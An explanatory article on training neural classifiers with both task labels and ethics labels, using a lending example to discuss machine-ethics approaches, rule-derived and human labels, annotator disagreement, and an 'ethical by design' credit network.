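# Training neural classifiers on ethics labels, task labels and formal rules

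## What does it mean to train a classifier on ethics labels as well as task labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A neural classifier learns to do this from examples already labeled with the right category. A lender, for instance, may train one on old loans to predict whether new applicants are likely to repay or default. Developers usually train such a classifier only on task labels, which here record whether each borrower repaid. Some researchers add ethics labels, which record whether a decision respects a norm, a stated standard for what the lender may or ought to do. The norm may come from law, company policy or moral philosophy.

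### One loan, two labels

For example, a warehouse worker who brings home 2,000 euros a month asks for a loan with monthly instalments of 900 euros. She has held the same job for eleven years and repaid two earlier loans on time. The lender's files show that she went on to pay every instalment of the new loan. Her *task label*, the label for the decision the lender wants from the program, is therefore "low default risk".

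Suppose the lender also has a rule against granting any loan whose instalments would take more than 40 percent of the borrower's take-home income, and this borrower's would take 45 percent. The *ethics label* is then "violation" for granting the loan and "compliance" for refusing it. An ethics label depends on both the case and the decision, while the task label here depends only on the case. The task label supports granting this loan and the ethics label counts against it, yet both are correct, because a borrower can pay every instalment by going without heating.

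The 40 percent rule is a *formal rule*, meaning it is precise enough for a program to check. A few lines of code could produce the ethics label for every loan in the files. Vaguer norms, such as "do not exploit people in difficulty", need a human judge or some other source of labels.

The classifier computes its answer from *features*, which here are the facts in the worker's file, such as her income and her years in the job. A *training label* is the answer that accompanies an example during training. A neural network has one or more *hidden layers* between input and answer. Each layer is a row of simple units, and each unit uses adjustable weights to combine the incoming numbers into an intermediate value. An *output head* is the final set of weights, which turns those intermediate values into an answer. One hidden layer can feed two heads, one for default risk and one for compliance. The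 *loss function* measures how far the answers are from the labels, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

The simplest way to use both labels is to add two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{ethics}}$$

The developer picks a number, λ, that sets how much the ethics label counts. Suppose the first head gives the worker a 0.8 probability of repaying, the second gives a 0.3 probability that the loan violates the rule, and both labels are 1. If the loss is the squared error, the task loss is 0.04 and the ethics loss is 0.49. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.285. The ethics head contributes 0.245 of this, so its error has more influence on the next adjustment.

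A network with these two heads learns to report violations, but not to avoid them. It may correctly output both "low risk" and "violation" for the same applicant, leaving the lender to decide what to do. A developer who wants the norm to change the decision must also penalise forbidden decisions during training or block them afterwards.

### Functional and normative conditions

The worker's steady job and clean record are *functional conditions*, facts that matter for getting the task right, because they help predict whether she will repay. The share of her income that the instalments take is a *normative condition* under the 40 percent rule, because it helps determine whether the lender may grant the loan. Which facts count as normative conditions depends on the norm in force. Under a rule against treating applicants differently by age, age would become one too.

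Some facts bear on both the ethics label and the task label. Instalments that take half a borrower's income also make default more likely, whatever the rule. If nearly all the loans above the 40 percent line in the lender's files went bad, a network could match both sets of labels by learning the single pattern that heavy instalments go with bad loans. Only unusual borrowers like the warehouse worker would reveal that it had not learned to tell the two labels apart.

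Complying with a norm also doesn't make the norm right. The lender could have drawn the line at 60 percent, or written a rule to refuse everyone from a poor district, and a network could comply perfectly with either. *Ethical compliance* means only that a decision agrees with a given set of norms. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) explained why moral behaviour is harder to specify than the task. A good chess computer wins chess games and a good search engine finds what its user wanted, but people disagree about what moral behaviour requires. They set aside whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent, and asked only how to get one to act as if it were.

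### Rules written in advance

That engineering question defines machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. The field has three traditional approaches, which *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach) calls top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes a top-down approach, in which designers start from an ethical theory or a set of laws and use it to govern how the whole system evaluates an action. Examples include utilitarianism, the golden rule and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The 40 percent rule is similar but much narrower in scope. Anyone can read it, and it provides the reason for any refusal based on it.

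A rule can give bad results in cases its writers did not foresee. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) applies Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm, to a self-driving car. Read literally, the law rules out sudden braking even to prevent a collision, because braking hard can give the passengers whiplash. The car might never leave the driveway. Designers can add exceptions, but new situations keep arising, both on the road and in lending. The 40 percent rule, for example, would also turn away someone who needs the money for an urgent operation.

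### Norms learned from examples

Bottom-up designers do not define right conduct at the outset. In Wallach's account, any goal the system has is more like an ideal to be discovered, which it approaches through learning or simulated evolution. A lender using this method would skip the 40 percent rule, ask people to label a few thousand loan decisions as acceptable or unacceptable, and train a network on those labels.

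Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a neural network to label cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher who rejects all general moral principles, had suggested that neural networks might show how a person could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini's network received short descriptions of what Jack did to Jill, or Jill to Jack. Killing that saved innocent lives was labelled "permissible", and killing for money "impermissible". Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reported that after training on 22 such cases, the network classified another 38 relatively well. It mistakenly accepted a killing out of revenge that also saved many innocents, until Guarini added six training cases that combined a motive with a consequence. It could also acquire a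 bias towards one sex if Jack and Jill did not perform matching acts in the training cases, and it could not give a principle or rationale for its answers. Guarini concluded that a network might manage to classify cases without moral principles, but that reclassifying them, as people do when they change their minds, was more problematic.

A later version, described in Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), makes the roles of the hidden layer and output easier to see. The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, whose target is 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It receives each case one phrase at a time, and 24 further units store a copy of the hidden values so that earlier phrases still affect the output when later ones arrive. Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. All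 the cases drew on the same two agents, two acts, six motives and eight consequences, so the test measured how well the network generalised, but only to new combinations of a small, fixed vocabulary.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that someone has imposed on her, and so escapes an invasion of privacy and nine months in bed. Guarini meant the case to represent abortion after rape and trained the network to classify it as impermissible, which it did. Yet the hidden-layer values for this case were closer to those of the permissible cases. The features that excused Jill had shifted the case towards the permissible group in the hidden layer, but the killing still outweighed them in the weights between the hidden layer and the output. Guarini took this as a sign of *contributory standards*, considerations that count for or against an act without settling the matter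 alone. On that reading, "killing is wrong" is one weight among several, and self-defence can outweigh it. No one had written such a standard into the program, but it is harder to establish whether the network had acquired one or merely behaved in a way that such a standard describes well.

Larger data sets have since replaced the Jack and Jill examples. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It reached 77 percent accuracy, measured by agreement with the people who took the survey. The persistent difficulty with the bottom-up route is that people's judgments may not be right. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a review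 of the field, class learning from such data as descriptive ethics, the study of how people judge and behave, rather than normative ethics, the study of how they should. Goodall had the same worry about recordings of human drivers. A driver may shove another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network trained to imitate drivers would learn to do the same.

These networks also learn only one task. Guarini's was trained only on ethics labels, so it never had to answer one question correctly while respecting a norm about another, which is what makes the loan case difficult.

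### Learning inside fixed rules

Hybrid designs combine written norms with learned ones. Goodall proposed one for automated vehicles, starting from a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past and risk a worse crash if the bus does not correct its course. A computer could score each manoeuvre X by its expected severity:

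$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here x ranges over the possible outcomes of the manoeuvre, P is the probability of each, and s is its severity. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest part technically. Choosing s is a moral decision, and an obvious choice can be badly wrong. If s is the cost in money, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet, which penalises that rider for being careful.

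Goodall's plan has three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on open rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users are protected first. Where the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, the car brakes and evades. The second phase adds a neural network. People rate how ethical possible actions and their results are in simulated and recorded crashes, without the time pressure of a real crash, and the network learns from these ratings. The first-phase rules still set limits, and the network handles the situations they leave unresolved. In the third phase, software would extract readable explanations from the network. Goodall wanted these partly because a manufacturer could otherwise hide a preference for its own passengers in the network's weights, and only long-term crash statistics would reveal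 it.

This was a proposal with no experiment, and Goodall wrote that the software for the second phase did not yet exist. The design also leaves a gap, because the boundaries protect people only in situations that the rules cover. The network is meant to handle the other situations, where there is no rule to check it against.

Examples can also supply missing rules. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) gave a customer-service chatbot a few written rules, such as one against giving customers incorrect information, and had a trainer label further replies as ethical or unethical. Their program used no neural network and instead searched for explicit rules that fit the labels. After one unethical reply, an unsupported claim that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, it produced a rule that classed every answer as unethical. After an acceptable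 reply, it narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. The learned rules are easy to read and to correct, but the test used only a small set of examples, and the trainer had to describe each reply in terms the program already had.

Training on both task labels and ethics labels does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. Zhong and colleagues concede that different people draw the line between bottom-up and hybrid in different places. If the 40 percent rule produces the ethics labels, the norm is set from above, but the network still learns it from examples. A 2020 lending network described as "ethical by design" worked in roughly this way. The difference from Goodall's arrangement matters for safety, because his rules still constrain the car on the road, whereas a rule that only supplies labels no longer constrains the network after training.

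Much therefore depends on how a developer combines the labels, whether any rule remains to stop a forbidden decision, and what the network's hidden layer comes to represent. That layer may represent the warehouse worker's repayment record and the share of her income that goes on instalments separately, or it may merge them into one pattern that serves for both labels. The hardest question is how much a test can show about this from outside, since a network that has learned the 40 percent rule will give the same answers on most loans as one that has learned something that usually coincides with it. An experiment with the rules for a welfare benefit had already raised this problem in 1993.

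## Where do ethics labels come from, and what do they record?

An ethics label can come from a program that applies a formal rule, from people who judge the case, or from a model that reads a written policy and judges the case in their place. Any of them may label the warehouse worker's loan a "violation", but the evidence behind the label, and the ways it can be wrong, depend on which one produced it.

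### Labels computed from a rule

A *rule engine* is a program that checks the facts of a case against a formal rule, such as the 40 percent rule, and outputs the label. (The rules in the 2020 lending network, called truth-makers, output probabilities instead.) The label records only what the rule implies, given the facts on file.

Such labels are consistent because the engine applies the same rule every time, but this also makes its errors consistent. If a clerk enters the worker's pay before tax, say 2,800 euros, the engine calculates a share of 32 percent instead of 45 and outputs "compliance" for granting the loan. If the lender's aim is to avoid loans that leave people cold or hungry, the engine will also mislabel every borrower whose savings could easily cover the instalments.

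If the rule is the whole norm and the records are complete, a network trained on these labels can at best match the program. It can do better only if the rule roughly approximates a vaguer norm or covers only some of the cases.

### Training on imperfect rules

*Weak supervision* is a method for norms that cannot be turned into one formal rule but can be approximated by several rough ones, called labelling functions. For the norm "do not exploit people in difficulty", a lender might write one function that votes "violation" when instalments exceed 40 percent of income, another that votes "violation" when the applicant has taken out three loans in a year, and a third that votes "compliance" when savings cover a year of instalments. Each function abstains on all other cases. A label model combines the votes into one label per loan. A network then trains on those labels with the whole loan file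 as input, including facts that none of the rules use.

The label model can estimate how reliable each rule is without any correct answers, because rules that are usually right tend to agree with one another. This works best when the rules rely on different evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses the method to find wrong official answers in tests where a program must translate a question into a database query. Signals of different kinds had an average correlation of only 0.081, and dropping any one kind lowered the detection score by up to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combining step may matter less than it seems, though. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared several label models in *Stronger Than You Think*, and a simple majority vote was among the best.

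A network can end up better than the rules it learned from. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) examines why, using film reviews and a deliberately crude rule. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives it no label. A classifier that only counts words can fit these labels exactly by putting all its weight on the two words, but it then repeats every mistake of the rule and can only guess at the reviews the rule left unlabelled. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language network, which gives similar internal values to sentences with similar meanings. This classifier could not easily fit a wrong label on one review without also getting similar, correctly labelled reviews wrong.

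Their theorem puts a number on this. For a classifier that gives the same answer to paraphrases of a review, and under some further conditions, it reads:

$$\text{error on true labels} \;\le\; \text{error on rule labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here α is the share of the rule's labels that are wrong, and c measures how thoroughly the wrongly labelled reviews are mixed in with the correctly labelled ones. If a group makes up a fifth of the correctly labelled reviews, its paraphrases must make up at least c times a fifth of the wrongly labelled ones. When c exceeds two thirds, the last term is negative and the classifier can make fewer errors than the rule that taught it.

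For negative reviews, α was 0.11, c was about 0.85, and the classifier disagreed with the rule on 12 percent of cases. This gives a bound of 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27), or about 0.09, and the measured error was 0.04. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong a third of the time and c was about 0.50. The bound was 0.37 and the classifier's error was 0.35, slightly worse than the rule's 0.33. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the classifier's error was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones, so it had learned to use more than the two words.

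Other theoretical work gives a similar explanation for the improvement. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw the hard ones from its pretraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher must generalise well and that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's errors.

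Of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the one closest to applying a norm uses sentences from the terms of service of 50 online platforms. The classifier must identify eight types of clause that may be unfair under EU consumer law, and more than 90 percent of the sentences contain none. A law graduate student wrote the labelling functions after looking at 24 labelled examples. A network trained first on the labels from those functions and then on 200 correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.58, compared with 0.35 for a network trained only on the 200 correct labels. F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses that the network finds, and a perfect score is 1.

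Dawei Zhu and colleagues had argued that about 50 correct labels often make weak supervision pointless. Zhang and colleagues found this roughly true of older and simpler tests, where hand labelling caught up with fewer than 200 examples in four cases out of six. On two of the new tasks, hand labelling needed more than 1,000. Better rules also made weak supervision more useful. When they raised the precision of the rules from 0.55 to 0.63 on a task about chemicals and proteins, the number of correct labels needed to catch up rose from about 800 to about 1,600.

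For ethics labels, this helps only when the errors are scattered among correct labels. If the lender thinks it wrong to refuse people above the 40 percent line who need an urgent operation, then all such cases are labelled wrongly. With no similar cases labelled correctly, the network will learn the refusals as part of the norm.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

People can label cases that no rule covers and take into account things that nobody thought to write down. A network trained on their labels may learn to take these things into account too, as Guarini's may have done with self-defence. But people produce labels by answering a particular question, and a small change in the question can change their answer.

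Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested a shortcut that many developers would find natural. Since a rule such as "no aggressive dogs" depends on a fact, one could ask people only whether the dog looks aggressive and let a program work out the violation. They wrote four short codes, each with three forbidden features:

| Dataset | What people saw | What breaks the code |
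|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of food | High sugar content; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Posts from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language |

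Each dataset had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition. In the *descriptive* condition, participants saw no code and said whether the item had each of the three features. A program then recorded a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. In the *normative* condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. No one took part in both conditions for the same dataset.

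The descriptive method produced more violations in all four datasets, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for Clothing and Comment, and between 15 and 20 for Meal and Pet. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to say that the feature was present when they could see the code. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent in Comment to 37.8 percent in Meal. Among the Meal items on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed, the share was 63 percent.

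Participants who saw the code also had more context, and "high skin exposure" can mean different things at the office and on a night out. To check whether this explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a further condition that added the setting, such as "an office or school", but no code. The gap remained. It also did not depend on whether participants were asked about violation or compliance, or on whether the judgment came before or after the features. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that participants gave close cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than wrongly describing a dog.

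The difference carried over to trained networks. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers with four output heads, one for the violation and one for each feature, and added the four losses with equal weight, much like the two-headed loan network. When tested against normative labels, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported more false violations than models trained on normative labels. The accuracy loss was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. On the Comment dataset, switching from a small language model to a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1 percent, while keeping the small model and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5 percent, though results varied a good deal between training runs.

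A model tested on normative labels has an advantage if it also trained on them, so the comparison cannot show which set of labels is right, only that developers cannot substitute one for the other. The gap may also be a different size in other settings, because the researchers picked items in which a forbidden feature was at least arguably present and recruited all participants through one crowdwork website.

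The 40 percent rule largely avoids this problem, since nobody has to judge whether 45 is more than 40. The problem would affect a rule against lending to "applicants in financial difficulty". Loan officers might tick a box for financial difficulty without knowing what it is for, and a rule engine might then turn each tick into a refusal. If so, the lender will probably refuse more people than the same officers would have refused if they had been shown the rule.

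### When annotators disagree

Annotators, the people who label data, also disagree with one another. Datasets commonly keep only the majority vote, but *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) keeps all the votes. It contains 32,766 real-life anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had shut the door in a salesman's face before he could speak. Other users reply with verdicts, and the dataset includes 626,714 of them, with a median of eight per anecdote. About 54 percent blame someone other than the poster, 30 percent blame the poster, and the rest blame everybody or nobody or ask for more information. The labels record the opinions of this one forum's users, who have read only the poster's side of the story.

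A standard classifier ends in a *softmax*, a function that turns the network's scores into one probability per answer. If it outputs 0.5 for "the author is wrong", that could mean that people will split evenly. It could also mean that they will all agree and the network cannot tell which way. Lourie and colleagues replaced the softmax with a *Dirichlet-multinomial* layer, which outputs a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each answer $j$. The average predicted share of votes for an answer is its α divided by A, the sum of them all. The size of A shows how firmly the network predicts those shares. If $Y_j$ of N people choose answer $j$, the probability of that set of votes is:

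$$P(Y \mid \alpha) = \frac{N!\,\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N + A)} \prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_j + \alpha_j)}{Y_j!\,\Gamma(\alpha_j)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Training adjusts the network to make the observed votes more probable, so the loss is the negative logarithm of their probability.

With eight people and two possible answers, if both α values are 50, the formula gives a probability of 0.26 to a four–four split and 0.005 to all eight choosing the first answer, so it predicts controversy. If both values are 0.1, those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.39, so it predicts agreement but not which answer people will agree on. A softmax would output 0.5 for each answer in both cases.

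The layer helped a little in the experiments. Lourie and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the real votes. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 1.043 when trained on majority votes and 1.027 with the new layer, against an estimated best possible score of 0.735. But an ordinary softmax trained on the vote shares also scored 1.027 and was better at predicting the most popular verdict, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the minority votes. Unlike the softmax, the layer distinguishes disagreement among the public from uncertainty in the network's prediction, which a lender would want to know before deciding whether to send a case to a human.

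Vote shares still treat annotators as interchangeable. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained a network to predict each annotator's labels. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for five moral themes, such as care and loyalty. The simplest version computes shared scores for a tweet, then adds three numbers for each annotator, one for each possible label, to account for habits such as a tendency to see harm. A stronger version gives each annotator a separate set of output weights. A network that ignored who was labelling had an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 on individual labels, compared with 66.8 for the simplest version and 72.8 for the stronger one. The gain was largest for purity, one of the themes on which the annotators agreed least.

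Much of the disagreement was therefore stable enough to predict, which random carelessness would not be. But when Ren and colleagues averaged the 23 predicted opinions into one answer, the stronger version matched the combined labels much less closely than the ordinary network did. Some groups of annotators had never labelled the same tweets, so the average included guesses about what people would say on topics they had never seen. Combining opinions is an even harder problem for a lender, which has to grant or refuse the loan, because predicting 23 opinions doesn't settle whose opinion should count.

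How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes about the task, unclear wording in the policy, and real differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people, and fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply, a mistake that clearer instructions would fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly address. Annotators also differed by age and level of education, and for most demographic groups a majority vote erased some judgments that a conversation was unsafe.

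Even mental-health experts disagree about the safety of AI responses, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the different normative frameworks they work from. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety labels for AI-generated images, annotators agreed slightly less where their comments raised concerns about care or purity.

Labels can be useful even when annotators disagree. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) rated borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model trained on their combined labels scored 0.811 on new data, compared with 0.800 when trained on the dataset's original labels. The improvement is small, but the model, training method and prompts were the same in both runs.

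### Labels from a model that reads a policy

A language model can now label cases in place of a human annotator. The developer gives it the policy and a case, and stores its answer as the label. This costs little, and the developer can relabel the cases whenever the policy changes. The label records one model's interpretation of the policy, which may differ from what the policy's writers meant and from another model's interpretation.

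Oesterling and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and smaller Qwen models, label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the responses, even when both models came from the same developer. The datasets came without detailed guidelines, so much of the standard for "safe" came from the models themselves. Newer models may agree more.

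More specific instructions do change the labels. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, then fitted a simple model to each copy's labels. The simple models' only inputs were which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, occurred in a text. The model fitted to the first copy's labels did not use weapon-related concepts, and the model fitted to the second copy's labels did not use drug-related ones.

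The same technique shows that a network could predict most of these labels without learning any policy, by associating certain topics with "unsafe". Across the five ordinary annotators and two datasets, the presence or absence of concepts was enough to predict between 71 and 83 percent of the labels. A network trained on the labels might also correct some of the annotator model's scattered errors, as Lang's classifier did with the film reviews. But if the model consistently misapplies a clause of the policy, the network will learn the same error, and adding more labels from that model will not correct it.

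### Can observed judgments justify a norm?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that even if all these errors disappeared and a network could predict exactly what people think of any loan, it would not follow that the lender ought to act on the prediction. They appeal to the *is-ought gap*, the principle that purely factual premises cannot establish what anyone ought to do. The fact that most people find a loan acceptable implies that the lender may grant it only with a further premise, for instance that machines ought to share our values. That premise is itself normative, so a survey cannot establish it.

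This matters in practice because the judgments may be bad. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, was soon repeating racist remarks. Choosing better annotators only partly helps, since studies have found that irrelevant factors sway even professional ethicists' intuitions. To decide which annotators are better, a developer also needs a standard that does not come from the annotations.

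Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid in which ethical theory supplies the principles and data settle the facts. They start from an *action plan*, which pairs an action with the reasons for it. A principle then yields a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical, and observation determines whether it is true. One of their principles, generalisation, requires that a person could still act on the same reasons if everyone else did too. In their notation, where C stands for the reasons and A for the action, agent a's plan passes only if:

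$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \land C(a) \land A(a)\big)$$

In words, agent a can rationally believe it possible that everyone with these reasons takes the action while the reasons still hold for a and a also takes it. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy to get away with fails this condition, because shops would lock up their watches if everybody did the same. Likewise, an ambulance driver may not use the siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did this. Whether they would is an empirical question that surveys and machine learning can help answer.

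Kim and colleagues' method can be applied to the warehouse worker's loan, though they do not discuss lending. The lender's plan, to grant a loan whenever the applicant wants it and will probably repay, most likely passes the generalisation test. If every lender followed it, each would stop lending to people who already owed too much elsewhere, because those people would be unlikely to repay. The plan could fail in a country where lenders cannot see one another's loans, and default records would help to show whether it does. A second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The worker consented by asking for the loan, but her consent was informed only if she understood how little it would leave her to live on.

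The third principle, utility, is the hardest for the loan to satisfy. Granting the loan must do at least as much good overall as any other permissible option, such as spreading the same sum over more years with instalments of 700 euros, or 35 percent of her income. To check this, the lender needs to know how borrowers in her position live, including whether they go without heating. It cannot learn that from its repayment records, because she paid every instalment. If the data showed that the longer loan would leave her better off at little cost to the lender, the label for the original loan would be "violation" because a better option was available, rather than because most annotators disliked the loan.

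This is a better justification than a vote, but it leaves much undecided. The method does not produce the 40 percent figure, which would at best be a convenient approximation of many separate comparisons. The result also depends on how one weighs a cold winter against whatever the loan pays for, and on whether one accepts the principles at all. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why they find the principles reasonable but do not try to defend them in full. A critic who thinks adults should be free to take on any debt they understand would keep the autonomy test, drop the utility test, and label the same loan "compliance".

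The finding about dogs and school meals also applies to the hybrid. Someone has to label the factual premises, and "this loan would cause hardship" is no more precise than "this dog is large". Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that people who see only the factual question would find hardship more often than people who know that a yes means a refusal. Kim and colleagues could reply that this leniency is one more observed habit and doesn't establish what the lender ought to do. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct, and point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. They advise developers to disclose the exact question their annotators answered, and anyone who uses a model to judge violations to test it on labels from people who were shown the rule.

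## How does one network learn a decision and its ethical consequences together?

If a lender's network has separate heads for default risk and compliance, the lender has to resolve any conflict between their outputs. Rossini, Croce and colleagues (2020), in *Actionable Ethics through Neural Learning*, built a network whose last layer instead assigns a probability to each combination of decision, ethical benefit level and ethical risk level. For each decision, the lender can add up only the probabilities of combinations with acceptable consequences, then compare the totals.

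Three of the five authors worked for the consulting firm PwC in Italy and the other two for the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Their example is a bank that uses machine learning to grant or refuse short-term loans. They call the network "ethical by design" because they introduce the norms during training. They give several reasons not to rely on a later audit. An auditor can try only a small part of the possible inputs, and real applicants may differ from those in the test. A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor could hardly count the wrongful refusals.

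The missing refusals are a problem for training too. Rossini and colleagues trained their network on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 200 datasets, points out that German Credit contains only loans the bank granted. A network trained on it therefore has no examples of the people the bank turned away, whatever norms the developer adds.

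### Norms given in advance

Rossini and colleagues take the ethical principles as given, write them as formal rules, and train the network to reproduce what the rules imply, so the network does not discover what is ethical. Guarini instead gave his network verdicts but no principles.

The rules belong to an *ontology*, a structured description of the concepts in an area and how they relate. It needs general concepts such as "person", lending concepts such as "loan", and an ethical component containing the norms. Rossini and colleagues also want a component for the cultural context, because people in different countries and industries disagree about acceptable conduct. A principle in the ethical component specifies an outcome that it would be unethical to allow or cause.

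*Ethical features* connect such a principle to a loan file. The bank records facts such as age and sex, but not "gender equality" or "social inclusiveness", so a rule has to derive these from the recorded facts and the decision. Some ethical features are benefits, which a good decision should increase, and others are risks, which it should reduce. Benefits and risks are scored separately, so a decision can score high on both, as with a loan that would help a family now but might ruin it later.

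### How a rule scores a decision

A *truth-maker* is a rule that takes a case and a decision and outputs probabilities of ethical benefit and risk. For each benefit or risk, it spreads the probability over five levels: very low (0.1), low (0.25), mild (0.5), high (0.75) and very high (0.9). It can therefore represent a benefit that is probably high but might be only mild. *Ethics by Design for Intelligent and Sustainable Adaptive Systems* (Squadrone, Croce and Basili, 2023), a follow-up with more datasets, uses the same five levels.

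In the lending experiment, the two possible decisions are the classes low and high default risk. The bank grants the loan if the risk is low and refuses it if the risk is high. "Grant" and "refuse" are clearer names for these decisions, since "risk" otherwise means both the risk of default and the risk of acting unethically.

The experiment uses two truth-makers. One, called "cultural inclusiveness", favours lending to foreign workers. The other, "motherhood fostering", favours lending to women with children and, to a lesser extent, to men with at least two. Rossini and colleagues published the levels for "motherhood fostering":

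| Applicant | Granting the loan | Refusing the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, two or more dependants | Very high benefit, very low risk | Very low benefit, very high risk |
| Woman, one dependant | High benefit, low risk | Low benefit, high risk |
| Man, two or more dependants | High benefit, mild risk | Low benefit, mild risk |

Each entry stands for two bell-shaped distributions, one for benefit and one for ethical risk, centred on the levels named. The rule depends only on the applicant's sex, the number of dependants and the decision. It ignores income, so it scores a loan to a mother as beneficial whether or not she can afford the instalments. It also counts dependants rather than children, so a woman who supports her elderly father would qualify.

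Several truth-makers may apply to the same case. The ontology then gives each one a weight and averages their probabilities:

$$P(e_j = v_k \mid i, d) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,P(e_j = v_k \mid i, d, t)$$

Here $e_j$ is one ethical feature, $v_k$ is one of the five levels, i is the case, d is the decision, and P(t) is the weight of truth-maker t. If no truth-maker applies, the paper's main text gives all five levels equal probability, while the appendix centres the distributions on "mild", and neither default favours good or bad.

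The *ethical signature* of a case and decision is the list of all these probabilities. With one benefit and one risk, it has ten numbers, five for each. If the ontology has several benefits, the network also needs an overall benefit distribution, which again averages the separate ones. The same applies to risks. A training case has one signature because its label fixes the decision, while a new applicant has one for each possible decision.

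### Measuring compliance as a distance

Rossini and colleagues judge a decision by comparing its signature with two reference points. The *ethical optimum* puts most of the probability on very high benefit and very low risk, while the *ethical minimum* puts most of it on very low benefit and very high risk. A decision complies with the ontology if its signature is closer to the optimum than to the minimum.

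The definition allows any valid distance between probability distributions, and the choice can change the result. Suppose two rules disagree about a loan, and their average gives benefit a 0.3 probability of being very low, 0.5 of being high and 0.2 of being very high, with ethical risk centred on mild. The loan is nearer the optimum if the distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, because "high" is only one step from "very high". It is nearer the minimum if the distance compares the probabilities level by level and ignores the order of the levels, because 0.3 on "very low" is more than 0.2 on "very high".

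A smaller difficulty is that when a signature is neutral, compliance depends on how the developer settles ties. If no rule applies to an applicant, the signature is equally far from the optimum and the minimum whether the bank grants or refuses the loan. The method for settling ties should not affect which decision the network prefers, since both get the same verdict, but it could noticeably change the share of decisions reported as compliant.

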